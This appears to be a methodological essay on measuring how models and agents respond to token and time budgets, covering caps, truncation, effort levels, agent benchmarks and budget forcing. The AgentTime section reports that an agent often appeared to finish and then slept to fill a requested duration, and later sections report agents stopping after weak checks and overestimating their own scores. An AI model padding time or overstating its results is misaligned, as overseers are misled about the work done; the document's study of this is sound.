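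Taking logarithms keeps a constant percentage error from affecting the slope, so Gema and colleagues' approximate token count for Claude would still give a sound estimate. Counting a constant number of extra tokens lowers the slope. Suppose a model's reasoning doubles from 500 to 1,000 tokens when its budget doubles, and its answer always takes 1,000 tokens. The slope for reasoning is 1, but the slope for total output is only 0.42, because the total rises from 1,500 to 2,000 tokens.

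We can roughly estimate the precision of such a slope from Bai and colleagues' data. If token use varies lognormally between runs, a typical twofold spread among four runs implies a standard deviation of about 0.34 in $\ln u$. With one run at each of two budgets a factor of 4 apart, the slope for a single task then has a standard error of $0.34\sqrt{2}/\ln 4 \approx 0.35$, which is too imprecise to be useful. Averaging over 50 tasks reduces the standard error to about 0.05, and using four runs per budget instead of one halves that.

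The last check compares the ends of the sweep:

$$\text{top-to-bottom ratio} = \frac{\bar{u}_{\text{top}}}{\bar{u}_{\text{bottom}}}$$

The ratio of average tokens used at two settings can be calculated without a number for the allowed budget, so it also works for effort levels. For example, in Zeng and colleagues' results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on four sets of mathematics problems, average use rose from 587 tokens at low effort to 837 at max, a ratio of 1.4, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 56.8%.

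The share of responses that hit the cap is missing, so that result isn't clear evidence that more reasoning hurts. The team told the closed models to think for at most 2,048 tokens, which it describes as a soft instruction for most of them. The OpenAI results look more like the effect of an enforced limit. For instance, the older o1 model averaged 1,976 tokens on AIME and got nothing right. Higher effort may have pushed more of GPT-5.6 Sol's responses into the limit.

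None of the checks can establish why token use stayed flat. The model may have stopped where it would have stopped anyway, or the setting may never have taken effect. Potash found that Gemini 3 models accept a request containing only Google's old numerical thinking budget, but ignore the number and run at their default level. In a sweep over that number, the slope of token use would be about zero whatever the model was capable of.

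### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator runs one model on the same tasks with three output caps and records the following.

| Allowed budget | Mean used | Share at cap | Accuracy | Use ratio | Slope from previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4k | 3.1k | 61% | 48% | 0.78 | |
| 16k | 6.8k | 4% | 57% | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 64k | 7.0k | 0% | 57% | 0.11 | 0.02 |

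When every task runs at every setting, as here, the slope of the averages is a reasonable shortcut for the average of the task slopes. From 4k to 16k it is

$$\frac{\ln(6.8/3.1)}{\ln(16/4)} = \frac{0.786}{1.386} = 0.57,$$

and from 16k to 64k it is $\ln(7.0/6.8)/\ln 4 = 0.02$. The allowed budget rose 16-fold over the sweep and the used budget 2.3-fold (7.0/3.1).

Most runs hit the cap at 4k tokens. Raising it to 16k let more than nine in ten of those runs finish, and accuracy rose by 9 points. Raising it again to 64k barely changed token use. The average rose by 200 tokens, all from the 4% of runs that the 16k cap had truncated, which each used about 5,000 more. For the other 96%, nothing changed except the random sampling.

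This sweep contains almost no information about reasoning beyond an average of 7k tokens, so the accuracy column alone can't show that the model stops benefiting from reasoning at 16k. The slope for the whole sweep, 0.29, is also misleading because the response was fairly strong at first and then absent, rather than weak throughout.

### Why a pooled slope misleads

Evaluators often allow more tokens for harder tasks, and models use more tokens on harder tasks whatever the limit. A single line fitted to all the tasks will therefore show token use rising with the limit, even when the limit has no effect.

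Zeng and colleagues' data show how large the error can be. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 2,830 tokens on MATH-500 and 8,332 on the harder AIME problems. No response on either benchmark went over 16K, so any cap from 16K upwards would have left both averages where they were, and the true slope in that range is zero. Now suppose that an evaluator allows 16K for MATH-500 and 64K for AIME. The budget is four times as large on AIME and use is 2.9 times as large, so the pooled slope is

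$$\frac{\ln(8{,}332/2{,}830)}{\ln 4} = 0.78.$$

If harder tasks had larger budgets, the model would appear to respond strongly to the budget even if the budget had no effect on its token use. Running every task at more than one budget removes this problem, because each task can then be compared with itself. If each task has been run at only one budget, no later analysis can separate the effect of the budget from the effect of difficulty.

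Pooling also distorts the relation between token use and accuracy, but in the opposite direction. Bai and colleagues found that agents were less accurate on problems where they used more input tokens, most likely because those problems were harder. This doesn't suggest that cutting the agents' budgets would help.

Averaging over tasks can also hide differences between them. When Zeng and colleagues raised the nominal budget of Gemini 3.1 Pro from 2K to 8K tokens, its average use rose only slightly on MATH-500, from 1,274 to 1,385 tokens, but more than doubled on AIME, from 2,020 to 5,163. The slopes on a log-log scale are 0.06 and 0.68.

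### Small models choosing a bid

Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026), in *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, publish nearly everything the checks require. They gave six open-weight models of 4 to 14 billion parameters a simple bidding task. The model sees what an item is worth to it and a menu of five or seven bids, each with an estimated chance of winning, and has to choose the bid with the highest expected profit. A calculator can solve the task exactly. The team measured how much of the gap between a model's score without reasoning and the calculator's score the reasoning closed. These are the results for the version based on eBay prices:

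| Model | Mean used, cap 1,024 | Share at cap | Median used, cap 4,096 | Share at cap | Gap closed at each cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 1,008 | 86% | 1,327 | 0.6% | 96%, 99% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 1,002 | 87% | 1,364 | 6.8% | 49%, 91% |
| Qwen3-4B | 950 | 70% | 1,390 | 1.1% | 91%, 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 969 | 73% | 1,226 | 0.6% | 87%, 100% |
| Qwen3-14B | 870 | 46% | 980 | 0.0% | 89%, 100% |
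| Granite-3.2-8B | 560 | 0% | not run | not run | 72%, not run |

For four models, the 1,024-token cap truncated at least 70% of runs. With the 4,096-token cap, nearly all runs ended before reaching the limit, typically after using about a third of it or less. Raising the cap from 1,024 to 4,096 therefore affected how many tokens most of these models used, but raising it again to 16,384 would have little effect. The exact slope of token use against the cap can't be calculated because the published figures are means at one cap and medians at the other.

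Granite is the exception, because the missing run at the higher cap would have added nothing. Granite never reached the lower cap, and the team used greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most probable token. With the same software and hardware, a higher cap would have produced the same text. Granite's 72% doesn't show what it could do with more reasoning.

A higher cap may not help even when a model often hits the current one. DeepSeek's model hit the lower cap 86% of the time but had already closed 96% of the gap. Khaleti and colleagues asked for an answer after truncation, and by then the model had usually worked out the value of every bid, so the cap mostly cut text that wouldn't have changed its choice.

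Much of Phi-4-mini's jump from 49% to 91% probably has a cause other than longer reasoning, even though it looks like the strongest evidence for longer reasoning in the table. When the cap cut the model off, the team asked for the answer without first inserting the end-of-thinking marker. In a separate test at 768 tokens, inserting the marker first raised the gap closed from 41% to 84% with no additional reasoning. With the higher cap, the model nearly always produced the marker by itself. The checks can establish that token use increased, but not that the increase raised the score.

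### Six models with 256K tokens

Zeng and colleagues' figures for AIME, MATH-500 and two other mathematics benchmarks include six models with a limit of 256K tokens per response. Average use ranged from 4,844 tokens for Gemini 3 Flash to 18,099 for Qwen 3.6 Plus, which gives use ratios of about 0.02 and 0.07. Qwen used the most tokens on AIME, where it still averaged only 30,755, or 12% of the limit.

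To score the models at lower budgets, the team reused the original responses instead of running the models again, and marked as wrong any that were longer than the lower limit.

| Limit | Gemini 3 Flash, mean used | Accuracy | Qwen 3.6 Plus, mean used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 2,860 | 58.6% | 3,727 | 21.0% |
| 8K | 4,106 | 73.8% | 6,492 | 38.5% |
| 16K | 4,802 | 90.4% | 10,678 | 55.9% |
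| 32K | 4,844 | 91.4% | 15,207 | 80.0% |
| 256K | 4,844 | 91.4% | 18,099 | 92.2% |

Truncating long runs is a mostly sound way to learn about caps that the model can't see, and it saves compute. One set of runs gives the results for every lower cap, with no sampling noise between them. It somewhat underestimates accuracy at low caps, because a truncated response sometimes contains a usable answer and an evaluator can also ask for one. The method can't measure how a model would behave if it knew its budget or ran at a different effort level.

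For Gemini, every step above 32K is nominal, and the step from 16K to 32K nearly is, with a slope of 0.01. A slope near zero justifies calling a step nominal only when the share of responses at cap at the lower budget is also close to zero. Qwen's step from 32K to 256K has a slope of only 0.08, because average use rose by 19% while the limit rose eightfold, but accuracy rose by 12 points. Under the team's scoring rule, all 12 points come from correct responses longer than 32K, so at least 12% of responses were at cap at 32K. A minority of very long responses can therefore raise the score substantially while barely changing average use.

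### Why voluntary stops succeed more often

The gap in *The Coupling Tax* between runs that stopped by themselves (99.0% correct) and truncated ones (31.8%) invites the idea that stopping voluntarily is good for a model. The runs are Qwen3-8B's on grade-school mathematics, with reasoning and answer sharing the 512-token cap. If $F$ is the fraction of runs that stopped by themselves, overall accuracy is a weighted average of the two groups:

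$$F \times 99.0\% + (1-F) \times 31.8\% = 0.374 \times 99.0\% + 0.626 \times 31.8\% = 56.9\%$$

The model used an average of 460 tokens per run, a use ratio of 0.90. Because 62.6% of runs reached the cap, this result measures the model under a severe restriction.

Easier problems and missing answers can both produce such a gap without any benefit from stopping, and the study's other results allow a rough estimate of each effect. With a cap of 2,048 tokens, the reasoning mode matched the model's non-reasoning mode, which had already scored 93.1% at 512 tokens and had little left to gain. The team used greedy decoding, so each run truncated at 512 tokens would start with the same text under the higher cap and then continue. If both modes scored about 93% at that cap, accuracy on the truncated runs must have risen from 31.8% to about 89%. On this estimate, about 58 points of the 67-point gap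 came from runs being cut off by the cap and the remaining 10 or so from harder problems, so these data show no benefit from stopping itself.

If stopping caused success, ending the reasoning early should raise the truncated runs to the level of the others. The team tried something close to this on the competition problems of MATH-500, passing unfinished reasoning to a separate step that only had to produce an answer. Compared with a similar procedure in which reasoning and answer shared one limit, accuracy rose by 12.2 points with 2,048 tokens of reasoning and by 2.2 points with 4,096. These gains are useful at a tight limit but fall far short of 99%.

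When a model stops on its own under a tight cap, its answer is still probably right. Stopping becomes a weaker sign of correctness as the cap rises, because the model also finishes harder problems. At 256 tokens, only 1.4% of runs stopped on their own, and all of them were correct. At 512 tokens, 99.0% of the runs that stopped on their own were correct, and by 2,048 that share must have been closer to the overall score. An evaluator who looked only at finished runs would see accuracy fall as the budget grew, even though the model was solving more problems at every step.

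## How agents use the time and tokens they are given

An agent can submit its work with most of its time or tokens unused, depending on the model, the task and the wording of the prompt. Unlike a model under a hidden output cap, an agent is often told its limit, either in the prompt or by a tool that reports the time left. A higher limit can therefore change how long the agent works even if the agent never comes close to reaching it. Most of the evidence is in hours, which include time spent waiting for programs to finish, so it is only a rough measure of how much the agent reasons.

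### Hours left unused

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a small language model that had only been pretrained and asked them to train it further for one benchmark, such as competition mathematics or function calling. Each run had one GPU and 10 hours. The prompt stated the time limit, and a script showed the time remaining. Four models and seven benchmarks made 28 combinations, and the strongest agents attempted each one three times.

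Most agents stopped well before the 10 hours were up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically stopped after two or three. For two other OpenAI models, the team also varied the effort level:

| Model and effort | Mean time | Share of 10 hours | Mean tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max, low | 3 h 45 min | 37% | 1.05 million | 15.5% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max, medium | 4 h 3 min | 41% | 0.96 million | 19.7% |
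| GPT-5.1 Codex Max, high | 5 h 29 min | 55% | 1.89 million | 17.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, medium | 53 min | 9% | 10.6 million | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, high | 1 h 39 min | 17% | 29.1 million | 17.8% |

The token totals of the two models probably count different things, since GPT-5.3 Codex is unlikely to have used ten times as many tokens as GPT-5.1 Codex Max in a quarter of the time. Both models worked longer at high effort than at medium, though GPT-5.3 Codex still left five sixths of its time unused. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored lower at high effort than at medium, and Rank and colleagues attribute this to the scaffold having to compress its history more often. For both models, the difference in score between medium and high effort is about as large as the variation between runs, so I wouldn't draw strong conclusions from either.

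Among agents that shared a scaffold, those that ran longer scored higher, and Rank and colleagues suggest that using more of the time could raise scores. But this is a correlation across different models. A stronger model may find more worth doing and also do the training better, in which case making a weaker model run longer would help little. Some agents also stopped early by mistake. Anthropic's scaffold, Claude Code, lets an agent start a training job in the background, and an agent could write its last message wrongly believing that the job would finish after the session closed. The team added a warning about this to the prompt.

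The team also varied the time limit. With one hour, agents scored about 10 to 12%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models. GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to 10 hours, while Claude Opus 4.5 levelled off at around five hours. The scores alone don't show whether Opus 4.5 stopped working at that point or kept working without improving. The team abandoned its 20-hour runs because agents often stopped before even 10 hours had passed, so a 20-hour score would not have reflected 20 hours of work.

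These models date from late 2025 and early 2026. Newer ones use more of their time, though how much they use varies widely. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) sets 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft or speeding up a database, with limits of 4 to 18 hours. No task has a pass mark. A score of 0% means no improvement on the starting solution, and 100% is an estimate of what current technology can achieve, so an agent nearly always has something left to improve.

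Fourteen models attempted every task eight times. Of the 2,912 runs, 91% ended when the agent made its final submission, and 59% ended this way with more than a tenth of the time left. On average, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol used 95% of the time limit, Claude Opus 5.5 used 75%, and Inkling, which scored 1.1%, used 8%. Claude Fable 5.1 used 65% and its successor, Fable 5.2, used 86%, so one version's usage does not reliably predict the next version's.

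### How use changes with the limit

Average use at one limit doesn't show how an agent would respond to another, so Cole and colleagues ran six models on all 26 tasks at eight limits, doubling from 1/128 of the normal limit to the full limit. For an eight-hour task, the limits ranged from under four minutes to eight hours. Each prompt stated the limit, and the software stopped any run that reached it and graded whatever the agent had produced. Each model made four attempts per task at the shorter limits and eight at the full one.

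| Model | Time used at 1/128 | At 1/16 | At 1/2 | At full limit | Stopped by limit at 1/128 | At 1/2 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 106% | 100% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 14% | 0.98 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 106% | 100% | 98% | 95% | 75% | 5% | 0.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 88% | 82% | 87% | 86% | 27% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60% | 67% | 75% | 75% | 1% | 0% | 1.05 |
| GLM-5.3 | 103% | 88% | 80% | 74% | 62% | 1% | 0.93 |
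| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 92% | 81% | 60% | 56% | 21% | 0% | 0.90 |

Values above 100% arise because the software checked the clock only between an agent's turns. The last column is an approximate within-task slope worked out from the published shares. Time used is the share multiplied by the limit, so for DeepSeek the slope over the whole sweep is

$$1 + \frac{\ln(56/92)}{\ln 128} = 0.90.$$

All six slopes are close to 1, so changing the limit did change how much each model used. The GPT models worked until they reached the limit or came very near it. The Claude models stopped on their own at a fairly steady share of the limit, 82 to 88% for Fable 5.2 and 60 to 75% for Opus 5.5.

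Opus works longer when its time limit is raised, but this is hard to see in logs from a single limit because it stops voluntarily with a quarter or more of the allowance left. Its working time grew about 160-fold over the sweep. The half-length limit stopped none of its runs, but doubling that limit still raised its score by 10.0 points. The earlier rule that a higher cap can gain no more than the share of runs at the cap holds only when the model doesn't know about the cap.

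Scores rose with every doubling for all six models, but at different rates:

| Model | Score at 1/128 | At 1/8 | At 1/4 | At 1/2 | At full limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.9% | 22.1% | 34.1% | 43.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.1% | 27.6% | 32.3% | 38.6% | 44.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.3% | 14.4% | 21.4% | 31.6% | 41.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.7% | 26.6% | 32.1% | 37.2% | 41.2% |
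| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.1% | 6.6% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 12.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.4% | 5.0% | 6.4% | 9.2% | 11.8% |

Each doubling of the limit added roughly 5 points for the GPT models, while the gain for the Claude models grew from about 2 points at the shortest limits to about 10 at the longest. Astra was ahead of Fable 5.2 at an eighth of the full limit but 10 points behind at the full limit. An evaluator who ran only one of these limits would get a clear ranking of the two models that would be wrong for the other limit.

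Agents given the same number of hours did not spend the same amount of time reasoning. At the shorter limits, the median GPT run spent 93 to 99% of its time generating text, compared with 32 to 73% for the Claude models. The GPT agents more often started long jobs in the background and kept working, while the Claude agents waited for them to finish. Fable 5.2 averaged 211 million tokens per run at the full limit and Astra averaged 89 million, but these totals include input, so they don't show how much each agent reasoned.

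### Changing only the stated limit

A longer limit lets an agent work longer, and the agent also learns from the prompt that it can. Cole and colleagues separated these two effects using runs of Opus 5.5 that never reached any limit. The enforced limit had no effect on those runs, so only the limit stated in the prompt could make a difference.

| Task and model | Stated limit | Runs | Mean hours worked | Gain over previous row |
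|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft design, Opus 5.5 | 4 hours | 96 | about 1.2 | |
| | 8 hours | 48 | 2.5 | 14.3 points |
| | 16 hours | 48 | 8.9 | 10.8 points |
| Storm-surge forecasting, Opus 5.5 | 4 hours | 48 | 2.3 | |
| | 8 hours | 48 | 3.4 | 7.1 points |
| Aircraft design, GLM-5.3 | 8 hours | 24 | 1.57 | |
| | 16 hours | 24 | 1.61 | none |

The 95% intervals for the three gains are 8.2 to 20.7, 2.1 to 19.3 and 3.6 to 10.5 points, in the order of the table. On the aircraft task, 38 of the 48 runs with an eight-hour limit finished within four hours, as did 40 of 48 on storm surge. Cutting these runs off at four hours without warning would have affected only ten aircraft runs and eight storm-surge runs, whereas telling Opus it had four hours changed how it worked from the start.

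The aircraft task allows twelve test flights in a simulator, and Opus used all twelve under every time limit. Opus made its twelfth flight after a median of 51 minutes with a four-hour limit and 79 minutes with an eight-hour limit. In both cases it usually submitted 15 to 20 minutes after that flight, because it could no longer check its changes. With a sixteen-hour limit, it spaced the flights about four times as far apart as with eight hours, and it kept working for a median of 2.6 hours after the last one.

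On four other tasks where the team compared full and half limits, Opus looked up its deadline in its first or second step. It stopped when it had too little time left to make another change and fully check the result, which explains why it used a steady share of its time limit in the sweep. An agent can pace itself this way because it can read a clock, unlike a model told to stay within a token limit.

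On the aircraft task, GLM-5.3's working time barely changed when the limit rose from 8 to 16 hours, with a slope of 0.04. The model flew at the same pace under both limits and stopped about 16 minutes after its last flight. Across the 26 tasks of the main sweep, its working time had risen almost in proportion to the limit. Raising the limit can therefore have little effect on working time in one task even when the benchmark average rises.

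The result for Opus is strong, but only Opus and GLM-5.3 were tested with longer time limits than normal, Opus on two tasks and GLM-5.3 on one. The sixteen-hour runs used the same settings as the eight-hour runs they are compared with, but took place three days later. An outage interrupted the first set of storm-surge runs, and the team repeated the whole set under a rule it had written before seeing any scores.

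### Asking an agent to work for a set time

An agent can stop at 70% of a limit and still comply with it, but a request to work for a fixed time is met only if the agent uses all of that time. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) took 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks and told agents to work on each one "for a full" number of minutes or hours. Each agent was given three different durations per task, in separate runs, with each duration typically four times the previous one (for example, 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes). The longest was 60 hours. Agents could stop early or run over, up to a hidden cutoff at twice the longest duration requested for the task.

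| Agent | Within 5% of request | Early | Late | Typical miss | Within-task slope | Increase in runtime for a 16-fold request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.18× | 0.90 | 12.1× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.77× | 0.58 | 5.0× |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.86× | 0.24 | 1.9× |

Most of Astra's misses were small overruns on short requests. Fable usually ran over each task's shortest request, and it stopped early on the longest 89% of the time, at a median of 0.3 times the request. It mostly took as long as the task needed. Its slope is 0.59 when tasks are pooled but 0.24 within tasks, because harder tasks had longer requests.

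The scaffold explains little of this. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Fable in OpenAI's Codex and Astra in Claude Code on 34 of the tasks. Astra's slope exceeded Fable's by about 0.7 in either scaffold, and switching scaffolds changed either model's slope by only about 0.15. Fable tended to do most of its thinking before it first checked the clock, then count the requested time from that point. On one chemistry question, when asked to take 75 seconds, it thought for ten minutes before checking the clock and answered after fifteen.

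Finishing on time is also weak evidence that an agent was working throughout. The researchers read the transcripts of on-time runs on agent tasks, excluding plain questions. They counted an agent as working if its result changed in the last fifth of the run or a job it needed was still running. All four of Fable's on-time runs met this test, but only 11 of Astra's 49 did. In another 24, Astra was re-checking earlier work, which may have been useful. In the remaining 14, it appeared to have finished and then slept, running a command that does nothing until a set time has passed. Sol slept in 3 of its 13 on-time runs. These samples are small and come mostly from three benchmarks, but they are enough to rule out elapsed time as a measure of reasoning. An agent with a slope of 0.90 in hours could have a much lower slope in reasoning tokens.

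For nearly two thirds of tasks, the score was the same at the longest request as at the shortest, and it rose for only about a quarter. Many of the tasks had little room for improvement. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions that makes up 28 of the 222 tasks, the three agents averaged between 86% and 96% across all requests. Stopping early could lower the score on tasks where more work was useful. On one computer-use task, Fable stopped early and scored 36% under a 15-minute request but scored 100% under an hour-long one, though each figure comes from a single run.

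### Why Claude looks responsive in one study and not in the other

Claude agents on OWE-Bench changed their working time almost in proportion to the limit, while Fable 5.1 on AgentTime hardly changed it. Task type probably accounts for most of the difference. Every OWE-Bench task leaves room for more work, whereas on most AgentTime tasks an agent has little reason to continue once it has answered a question or fixed a bug. Fable's slope was 0.77 on the five AgentTime benchmarks with open-ended work, such as optimisation contests and training models, and 0.16 on the other thirteen. Because the model and the instruction were the same in both groups, this comparison is the best available evidence on the effect of task type.

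A model can miss every requested working time and still scale its work roughly in proportion to the request. On one optimisation problem, Fable worked for 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked for 10, 40 and 150. It used 36%, 30% and 41% of the requested time, much as Opus 5.5 stops at a steady share of its limit. AgentTime records all three runs as failures to follow the request, yet the slope of log time worked against log time requested is about 1. Someone checking whether a sweep of requested times changed how long a model worked needs this slope rather than the on-time rate.

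The wording of the instructions may also have changed the models' behaviour, since "work for a full eight hours" is an instruction to use all the time, while "you have eight hours" only states a limit. Nobody has run both wordings on the same model and tasks. The studies also used different Claude versions. OWE-Bench tested Fable 5.1 only at the full limit, where it used less of its time than either Claude model in the sweep.

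### Stopping on a failure, and carrying on with one

An agent's decision to stop can be weak evidence that it has succeeded, unlike in the grade-school mathematics runs of the previous section, where a model that stopped voluntarily under a tight cap was almost always correct. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to install the software behind 51 published research papers on a fresh machine, with 10 to 60 minutes per task. A hidden check then ran a short version of an experiment from the paper. The models passed 74 of 255 attempts. In 102 of the 181 failures, the agent stopped because it decided it had finished. At least 58% of voluntary stops were therefore failures, even assuming that every successful run also ended by the agent's choice.

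The agents tested their work before stopping, but they often tested something easier than the task required. For example, one task requires a training run with a particular fine-tuning method, but an agent might stop after confirming that the library loads or running a toy example, neither of which is enough to pass. GPT-5.4-Mini solved only 4 of the 51 tasks. Its failed runs lasted 5.8 minutes on average and its successful ones 10.2, because in most of its failed runs it chose to stop early. The average for successful runs is rough because there were only four, but there is no sign that the model stopped quickly because the tasks were easy.

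Much more skilled agents made a similar mistake on OWE-Bench. Cole and colleagues asked fourteen models to predict the hidden scores of their own finished runs, and all of them predicted too high, by 21 points on average. On a task about compressing a database's history, Opus 5.5 stopped about an hour early after concluding that it had little left to gain, though it had not tested its solution on larger, unfamiliar data.

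Agents also err in the opposite direction. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded five models working without a budget constraint on box-pushing puzzles, search questions, software problems and a simulated warehouse. It then replayed each run to the same model and asked it at every step to estimate a range for how much more of the budget it would need, or to say that success was impossible. In runs that went on to fail, the models still judged success possible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget had been used, and they recognised the failure only in the last fifth. In all four settings, all five models underestimated how much more they would need more often than they overestimated it.

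Ending runs at the first answer of "impossible" would have saved 28 to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points. Because Lin and colleagues asked only after the runs had ended, the results show that agents failed to recognise when they could not succeed, not that they ignored a budget they knew about. The weakest model often had the longest runs. On the software problems, Qwen3-235B took 63 turns on average and solved 33%, while Claude Opus 4.7 took 12 turns and solved 72%. Across models, longer runs went with lower scores here but with higher scores in PostTrainBench, which is a good reason not to rely on either correlation to predict the effect of more time.

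Agents may stop too early on some tasks and continue too long on others because some errors are easier for them to see. An agent can see that it hasn't finished when a box isn't on its target or a test keeps failing, but an installation that passes a weak check looks complete. If this explanation is right, agents will leave most of their budget unused on tasks where they can't see their own errors, and run into the cap on tasks where they can. None of these studies tested that directly.

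### What to expect by model and task

On open-ended work with a stated limit, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol are likely to use nearly all of it. Many runs will hit the cap when time is short, so the scaffold needs to save and grade unfinished work. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 are likely to stop with time left, but more time might still help them even if few of their runs reach the cap. The evaluator can test this by raising the limit stated in the prompt. Raising only the enforced limit gives these agents no reason to change their plans.

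On a task with a definite end, an agent will mostly take as long as the task needs, whatever the allowance. With no time limit or requested duration, the median AgentTime run lasted 13 minutes for Fable 5.1, 10 for Astra and 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A ten-hour allowance for such tasks will produce a use ratio of a few percent. Asking Astra to work longer will lengthen its runs, but the evaluator should read the end of some transcripts before counting the added minutes as work. A run can also end when the agent uses up a limited resource in the task, such as test flights.

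Predictions are weakest for models outside these studies and for new versions of the models in them. Before paying for a full sweep of limits, an evaluator can run the agent at two stated limits and analyse open-ended and closed tasks separately to see whether it responds to the limit.

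## Making a model reason longer by blocking its stop

Some agents work longer when told they have a longer limit, but raising a limit that a model can't see doesn't affect where it stops. Anyone who controls the software running the model can instead make it continue by deleting the end-of-thinking marker. This is the lengthening half of budget forcing, which Muennighoff and colleagues introduced with s1 in early 2025. It is the most direct way to test whether a model would score higher if it reasoned past its own stopping point. The gains so far are mostly small, and they depend on the model, the task and even the word inserted to keep the model reasoning.

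### The procedure

The software needs a minimum, a maximum and a string to insert. It then follows these steps:

1. Generate reasoning tokens as usual and count them.
2. When the model generates the end-of-thinking marker, check whether the reasoning has reached the minimum.
3. If it hasn't, delete the marker, append "Wait" and return to step 1.
4. If it has, keep the marker and let the model write its answer.
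5. If the count reaches the maximum before the model stops, insert the marker and let the model answer from the reasoning it has.

Deleting the marker sets its probability to zero at only one position, and the marker may still be likely at the next. The appended word changes the text the model continues from. In the worked examples s1 learned from, words like "Wait" come before a revision of the previous step, so the model is likely to continue with a check or a correction.

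The minimum amount of reasoning can be a number of tokens or a number of blocked stops. Muennighoff and colleagues blocked the stop two, four or six times, regardless of how long the reasoning was. Ringel and colleagues blocked it up to three times within a maximum of 8,192 or 9,216 tokens, and reserved another 1,024 tokens for the answer.

Step 5 alone can change a score by more than 50 percentage points. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.5-4B on GPQA Diamond with a total limit of 4,112 tokens per response. The model scored 4.0% with an ordinary cap and 60.3% when the software closed the reasoning at 4,096 tokens and asked for an answer.

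### The access it needs

Budget forcing requires access to the model's raw reasoning and a way to make the model continue from an edited version of it. Evaluators who host an open-weight model have both. NVIDIA's *Thinking Budget Control (Thinking-Token Limiter)* documents a server component that counts tokens while the model is reasoning and ends the reasoning at a set limit. This component enforces a maximum reasoning length, but evaluators still have to add a way to enforce a minimum.

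Evaluators can't use budget forcing on a closed model, because generation runs on the provider's servers and the raw reasoning is hidden, so they can't delete the end-of-reasoning marker or extend the text. Sending "Wait" as a new message is a different intervention, because the model has already finished reasoning and given an answer. All the evidence on budget forcing therefore comes from open-weight models, most of them small, and doesn't cover the strongest current models, which are closed.

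### Two more problems out of 30

Muennighoff and colleagues reported that budget forcing raised s1's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50.0% to 56.7%, or from 15 to 17 correct answers out of 30. They ran each problem once per setting, with greedy decoding, and 56.7% was the best result among the settings they tried on those problems. With that setting, the model averaged 7,320 reasoning tokens.

The team also compared strings, blocking the stop twice each time:

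| String appended | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop not blocked | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| None | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

"Wait" did best, but it beat "Hmm" by only one problem, on AIME. The evidence that appending nothing hurts performance is stronger, since it lowered the MATH-500 score by 14 problems out of 500.

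Part of s1's reported improvement on the other two benchmarks seems to come from the maximum token limit. Without any budget forcing, the model scored 92.6% on MATH-500 and 56.6% on GPQA Diamond. The higher scores in the table's first row match runs in which the software ended any reasoning that reached about 30,000 tokens, so that a model stuck in a loop still gave an answer. This limit accounts for the whole gain on MATH-500 and one of the three points gained on GPQA Diamond.

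Accuracy on AIME flattened at six blocked stops, and blocking too often could send the model into repetitive loops. Muennighoff and colleagues suggested rotating the strings, penalising repeated words or sampling at a higher temperature. They left open whether a model trained with reinforcement learning would gain more.

### How truncation produces a rising curve

The s1 paper's chart of accuracy against reasoning tokens shows a rise much larger than 6.7 percentage points because its line combines two interventions. Only the three rightmost points on the AIME curve come from blocking the model from stopping. At the other points, the software ended the model's reasoning at a token limit.

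Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, separated the two. On AIME 2024, Wu gradually lowered the maximum length for s1 and three other models, starting from a length each model rarely exceeded. Accuracy fell as the maximum did for all four, including two ordinary chat models not trained on long reasoning. Wu concluded that truncation is the main cause of the s1 curve, and perhaps the only one.

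Such a curve contains no information about reasoning past the voluntary stop. Suppose the model, left alone, stops after $n_i$ tokens on problem $i$. Let $c_i$ be 1 if its answer is then correct and 0 if not, and let $e_i(B)$ be the same for the answer it gives when the software closes its reasoning at $B$ tokens. With greedy decoding, accuracy on $N$ problems under a maximum of $B$ is

$$A(B) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{i:\,n_i \le B} c_i + \sum_{i:\,n_i > B} e_i(B)\right].$$

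No term depends on anything the model would write after token $n_i$. As $B$ rises, finished answers replace early ones, and once $B$ exceeds the longest $n_i$, accuracy stays at the unforced score. The curve would be the same whether another 20,000 tokens would solve every remaining problem or none of them, so extrapolating its slope to longer reasoning is unjustified.

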